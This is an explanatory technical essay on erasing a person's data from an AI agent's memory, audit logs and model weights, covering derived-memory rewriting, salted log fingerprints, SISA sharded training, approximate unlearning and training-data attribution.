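Rewriting recovered nearly everything in both designs. For the whole sessions, it took 19 minutes on one graphics processor after the smaller deletion and 27 minutes after the larger one. Rewriting only works if the company still has the original messages, so deleting sources after summarising them means that later erasure loses more. Keeping the originals searchable also reduces the loss before any rewriting. In the run with the smaller model, when the agent could search only derived memories, the search found the right session for 63% of questions before 1% of messages were deleted and 19% afterwards. When the agent could also search the messages, the share fell from 80% to 70%.

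Writing from four messages at a time makes most of the rewriting unnecessary, and the answers were better even when nothing had been deleted. Ameur and colleagues suggest that a small model loses less detail when it summarises short excerpts, so a stronger model might gain less. The test also didn't measure how many contradictions between distant messages the agent misses.

Dividing text into small portions has a drawback for a company that doesn't track lineage, because models copy more details word for word from short excerpts. When the smaller model received only two messages at a time and each item had a separate key, all 11 planted secrets leaked, compared with 7 when the model summarised whole sessions. Dividing the text therefore makes erasure less work only if the company also deletes what the agent wrote from it.

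### Secrets that other records imply

Each planted secret was in one message, with no hint of it elsewhere in the conversation. Information about Alice's leave would probably appear in more places. Her automatic reply gives the date of her return, a colleague asks who is organising the get-well card, and the accounts show a bill for flowers sent to a hospital. None of these derives from the note, so none is in its closure.

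*MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. It places 456 secrets in fifteen invented histories of one to three months. One or more messages state each secret, and about eight others together imply it, though none does alone. In one example, the secret is that the user's company has hired a firm owned by the company's finance chief's wife. The contract names the firm, a filing names its owner, a message about a dinner names the owner's husband, and a staff list gives his job.

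The researchers measured recovery in two ways. In the first, a model answered a multiple-choice question using the memory system's own search. In the second, it received all the surviving items that came from the disclosure or the related evidence. They tested five memory designs with four models:

| Deleted | Correct answers when the model received the surviving evidence |
|---|---|
| The messages that state the secret and everything derived from them | 85% to 99% |
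| Also ten more messages, chosen by a model from twenty search results | 39% to 76% |

On its own, closure deletion (the first row) barely reduced what a reader could work out, but it did reduce what the agent itself revealed. In a store that searched individual messages, correct answers through the normal search fell from over 90% to between 57% and 60%. An administrator who tests an erasure by questioning the agent could therefore overestimate how well it worked.

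Ten further deletions should have been enough, since breaking every route to a secret took an average of three well-chosen deletions. The main obstacle was finding the right messages. The search returned twenty messages that resembled the request, and these included only about half of the relevant ones. It could miss a filing that names a firm's owner, for example, because the filing doesn't resemble a request to forget a conflict of interest. When Zhang and colleagues let the model choose its ten deletions from sixty results instead of twenty, recovery fell by a further 12 to 24 percentage points.

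The second measure is demanding because it gives the reader exactly the right items and four answers to choose from, whereas an intruder would have to find those items among thousands. The results show that the independence assumption behind the closure guarantee can fail in ordinary-looking conversations, but they don't show how common such trails are, because the secrets were designed to leave one. Removing the trail completely would mean deleting contracts, filings and staff lists that the company needs for other reasons. For Alice, the company could delete the message about the card, shorten the description of the bill, and accept that somebody who knows her could still guess.

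### Permanent logs

The company's audit log creates the opposite difficulty, because removing the text of Alice's note from it would break the hash chain.

The compromise that Ojewale and colleagues describe, with the text in a separate store, avoids this if the company divides each entry before writing it. The table shows a possible division for the entry that records the arrival of the note:

| In the permanent log | In a separate store that allows deletion |
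|---|---|
| A random identifier for the item | The text of the note |
| The time and the type of event | Alice's name and the title of the file |
| A fingerprint that can't serve to test guesses | The random number used in the fingerprint |

The identifier has to be random because a name such as "alice-medical-leave" would give away the content. The record of the deletion must also leave the content out, since an entry such as "erased the note on Alice's medical leave" would restore what the company has just removed. OpenClaw's record of a forgotten session holds only the session's identifier, the agent, a general reason and the time. That is enough to keep the content from returning and to show when the operator acted on a request.

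An ordinary hash is not a safe fingerprint for short or predictable text, because anyone who has it can test guesses against it. Suppose the log entry contains the hash of a form with two fields, the type of leave and the return date. Five types of leave and 365 possible dates make 1,825 combinations, which a laptop can try in well under a second. A match reveals both fields. A long, freely worded email is much safer, because a guess has to match every character.

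The company can prevent such guessing by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it:

```
fingerprint in the log = hash( random number + text of the note )
```

While the company keeps the random number and the text in the separate store, an auditor can use them to check that the note matches the log. When Alice asks for erasure, the company deletes both. The fingerprint stays in the chain, so an auditor can still verify the chain and no entry is missing, but without the random number nobody can test a guess at the text against the fingerprint. Encrypting the text and destroying the key has a similar effect, and it also makes backups of the text unreadable, provided they don't contain the key.

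This protection makes later disputes harder to settle. With an ordinary hash, someone who found another copy of the note could prove that it was genuine. Once the random number is gone, nobody can prove that, even with the original. The log would still show that an item arrived on a certain day, that the agent wrote the summary from it, and that the company later erased it on request. If the missing note mattered to the case, a court would have only the company's account of what it said.

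The exception for legal claims offers a way around this while the late fee is in dispute. The company could remove the note from the agent's memory at once and keep one encrypted copy in the legal file, where the agent can't read it. It would also have to decide how much of the note the claim requires. It probably needs to show that Alice was away to explain why nobody confirmed the payment term, but not that her leave was medical. When the dispute ends, the company can destroy the copy's key without changing the log.

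## Deleting training data from a model's weights

The company could erase the note on Alice's leave because it had stored the note as text. Suppose it had also fine-tuned the agent's model (trained it further) on a year of company emails and notes, including that one. The note would have helped to set the model's weights, but no particular part of the weights would contain it.

### One example and every weight

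Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples and adjusts each weight so that the model predicts them better. The next step starts from the new weights, so each update depends on every example used before it, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning*.

In a lineage graph, the weights are a single item whose parents are all the training examples. Deleting the closure of Alice's note would therefore mean deleting the whole fine-tuned model and everything it has generated since.

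Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured how much one training example affects a model's weights. They trained pairs of small language models identically, except for one row of text among about 2.4 million. At the end of training, the two models' weights were 44% as far apart as those of models trained from different random starting points, but the test detected no difference in how well they did on new text. Fifty steps after seeing the row, models predicted a short passage in it better than models that hadn't seen it. By the end of training, this difference was too small to detect.

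The closure is also an upper bound here, because one example can shift the weights without leaving any detectable trace of its content. But a company can't assume this is true of a given record, because models memorise some private records and the lineage graph doesn't show which ones.

### Training in separate parts

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to make the closure smaller, called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

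1. The company divides the training data into parts, called shards, and puts each example in only one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models share nothing during training.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves the weights before each new slice.
4. To get an answer, it runs all the models and combines their outputs, for instance by majority vote.

To delete an example, the company looks up which shard and slice contain it, goes back to the weights saved before that slice, and retrains from there without the example. The other models weren't trained on the example, so they don't need retraining. The deletion is exact, because the procedure produces the same range of possible models as training without the example from the start. The procedure depends on a record of which data went into which shard and slice.

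Suppose there are 20 shards of equal size. One deletion affects one shard, or 5% of the data. If 20 people ask for deletions and their examples are scattered at random, a given shard escapes each request with a probability of 19/20 and escapes all of them with a probability of 0.95^20, or 36%. The company should therefore expect to retrain 64% of the shards, about 13 of them. For K requests handled together:

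```
share to retrain = 1 − (1 − 1/20)^K

K =  1:    5%
K =  5:   23%
K = 20:   64%
K = 60:   95%
```

With 60 requests, the company might as well retrain everything. SISA saves more if the company has to act on each request immediately. Twenty separate deletions then take about as much computation as one full training run, compared with twenty full runs for an undivided model.

Requests are also rarely distributed at random. If the company put all its personnel records in one shard, Alice's request and those of her colleagues would affect only that shard. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data that people are most likely to withdraw, but warn that this could make the model less fair. If members of one group withdraw their data more often, for example, the group's data would be concentrated in a few shards.

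Their tests used 20 shards of 50 slices each:

| Data | Deletions | Speed compared with full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times as fast | Under 2 points |
| Photographs of house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times as fast | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 categories | 39 | 1.36 times as fast | 19 points |

Accuracy fell so far on ImageNet because each model saw too few examples of each category. Starting every model from one already trained on public data reduces the drop, but SISA then can't delete any of that public data from the models.

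All of these models sort items into categories, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still develops the method on image networks. A language model would be harder to divide because the software would have to combine the predictions of 20 models for every token, which would take roughly 20 times the computation of one model of the same size. Each model would also have learned from only a twentieth of the text.

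An outsider can't confirm an exact deletion by examining the weights. Bourtoule and colleagues note that different datasets can produce the same weights, and that the same dataset can produce different weights. They treat the training procedure as evidence of deletion, provided the company carried it out correctly. An auditor would therefore have to check the training records, which need the same protection against tampering as a payment log.

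### Adjusting the weights afterwards

Most models have no such division into parts. Approximate unlearning changes the finished model instead. The usual method trains the model a little more, both to make the unwanted text less likely and to maintain performance on other text. This doesn't require knowing when or where the unwanted text entered the original training. Some methods change only the prompt or how the software chooses tokens, which leaves the information in the weights.

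Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether five methods of the first kind remove information. They invented 400 people, trained a model to memorise each one's birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and then used the methods to make it unlearn some of these details. After one method, the model usually answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense, but an auditor with full access to the model could still recover up to 97% of the postcodes.

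That is the worst result for one type of detail. The researchers had also trained the model to memorise everything, so a detail that appeared once in a real model's training data may be harder to recover. But Hu and colleagues describe their audit as simple and expect better ones to find more. The risk is greatest for models whose weights anyone can download, because the audit needs access that customers of a hosted model don't have.

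Removed information can also return by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover it when somebody later fine-tunes them on harmless data that doesn't contain it. A company could unlearn Alice's note in March and fine-tune the model on new invoices in June, after which the model could mention her leave again. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation: unlearning can change the part of a model that turns its internal state into words without removing the knowledge from that state.

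A newer method, from *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), makes a model resist relearning more strongly than several earlier methods do, though less strongly than retraining without the data. Another, from *Less is More* (2026), doesn't need the original training data, which would suit a company that no longer has it. However, in the paper's own tests, some of the suppressed behaviour could be recovered. These methods can make a model less likely to reveal Alice's leave in ordinary use, but they don't justify telling her that the company has erased it.

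### Matching an answer to training text

If the fine-tuned model mentions Alice's leave, the company may want to know which training text caused this. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the public training data of the institute's OLMo models for text that matches an answer. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows up to ten documents for each. It can search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds because its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that starts there.

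In one example, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the software shows web pages with the same words. A reader can then judge whether those pages are reliable. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. The sentence "payment is due within 60 days" will match many documents, but the model might have written it even if any one of them had been missing, and none of them justifies that term for this supplier.

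A missing match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks the match, so for longer passages the true source often no longer ranked first. If a model paraphrased Alice's note, the search would miss it for the same reason.

For deletion, searching the training data directly is probably more useful than tracing a model's answer back to it. A company that searches for Alice's name finds the examples that mention her, and if it trained the model with SISA, it also learns which shards to retrain.

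### Predicting what retraining would change

Influence estimates address cause more directly. They predict how a model's output would change if somebody retrained it without certain examples. The calculation gives each training example a number g, the rate at which the model's loss on a chosen sentence changes as the example gets more weight in training. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the sentence. The prediction for removing several examples is a sum:

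```
predicted change in loss = −(g1 + g2 + ...)
```

Suppose the sentence is "Alice is on medical leave", the note has a g of −0.30, and a colleague's email has a g of −0.05. Removing both should raise the loss by 0.35, which reduces the sentence's probability to about 70% of what it was.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report the best result for such predictions in *MAGIC*. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, then repeated the fine-tuning with random sets of 1% of the examples removed. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. To get this accuracy, they fixed the order of the data and every random choice, so that runs differed only in the missing examples. A company that didn't record these settings can't repeat its training run in this way.

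The method also takes a lot of computation. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) say that it needs a separate pass back through the whole training run for each output being explained. They propose versions that need less computation, which they tested on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

Estimates that need less computation already exist for larger models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on individual facts in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on all of their text and another without the sentences that linked the two names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For facts that only the first model had learned, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences were ones they had removed. At best, 35% were for a model trained on public-domain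 and openly licensed text, and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. The same estimates did much better on one grammatical pattern, at up to 86%.

With one of the methods, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model named only one half of the fact, for example Paris but not France. Such a sentence may have influenced the model, since frequent mentions make a name a more likely answer, but it doesn't support the answer because it doesn't state the fact. Even an accurate influence estimate would have this limitation.

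Researchers have not agreed that these estimates beat a plain text search. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that the search wins on some benchmarks and loses on others. Checking the estimates directly takes a lot of computing. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test that required 2,550 training runs for just 50 training examples on a small model.

Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment also shows a limit of exact deletion. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts that its text supported, and the model trained without the linking sentences still got about 400 of these right. The filters missed some sentences, and a model can sometimes guess an answer from related facts. Similarly, retraining without Alice's note might not stop the model from saying that she was away if other emails in the training data suggest it.

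### Keeping personal facts outside the weights

The company could avoid most of these problems by never training on the note and keeping it only in the agent's external memory. There it can find, correct and erase both the note and what the agent wrote from it, and restrict who can read them. Weights can't restrict information to certain readers, because everyone who can use the model uses the same weights. The erasure guarantee that Ameur and colleagues prove also covers only external memory, not weights.

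External storage has disadvantages too. The agent has to search it for each task, which takes time and tokens, and the search may miss what the agent needs. Somebody who steals an unencrypted store can read it, while extracting facts from weights takes some skill. Although data in a store can be deleted, ordinary deletion leaves copies behind.

The model also learns things in training that are hard to store as separate items, such as how the company words a reminder or sorts an unusual invoice. It learns these skills from thousands of examples, hardly any of which need to include a person's name. The company could remove the names from the training examples and keep the personal facts in the store. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which removing or anonymising names suppressed the learning of facts about the people named. But removing Alice's name may not be enough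 if the text still identifies her as the supplier's only contact.

For personal facts, the external store seems the better default because a company can fix the store's faults. But facts can move from the store into the weights if the company later fine-tunes the model on the agent's conversations, since it also trains on every memory the agent quoted in them. The lineage record therefore has to continue into training, with each fine-tuned model recorded as a derived item and its training examples as parents.

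In MemoRepair, Zhao and colleagues do this for adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. When somebody deletes a source, the lineage record shows which of an adapter's training examples to forget and which to keep. MemoRepair then applies approximate unlearning and checks how the adapter behaves. One of the unlearning methods they tested is also one of the five that Hu and colleagues audited, so an adapter might pass the check and still contain information from the deleted source.

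An adapter trained on a few thousand emails usually takes little compute to replace. The company can discard it and train a new one from the unchanged base model without Alice's note, which completely removes the note's influence. The company can't do the same for a web page about Alice that the model's provider used to train the base model.
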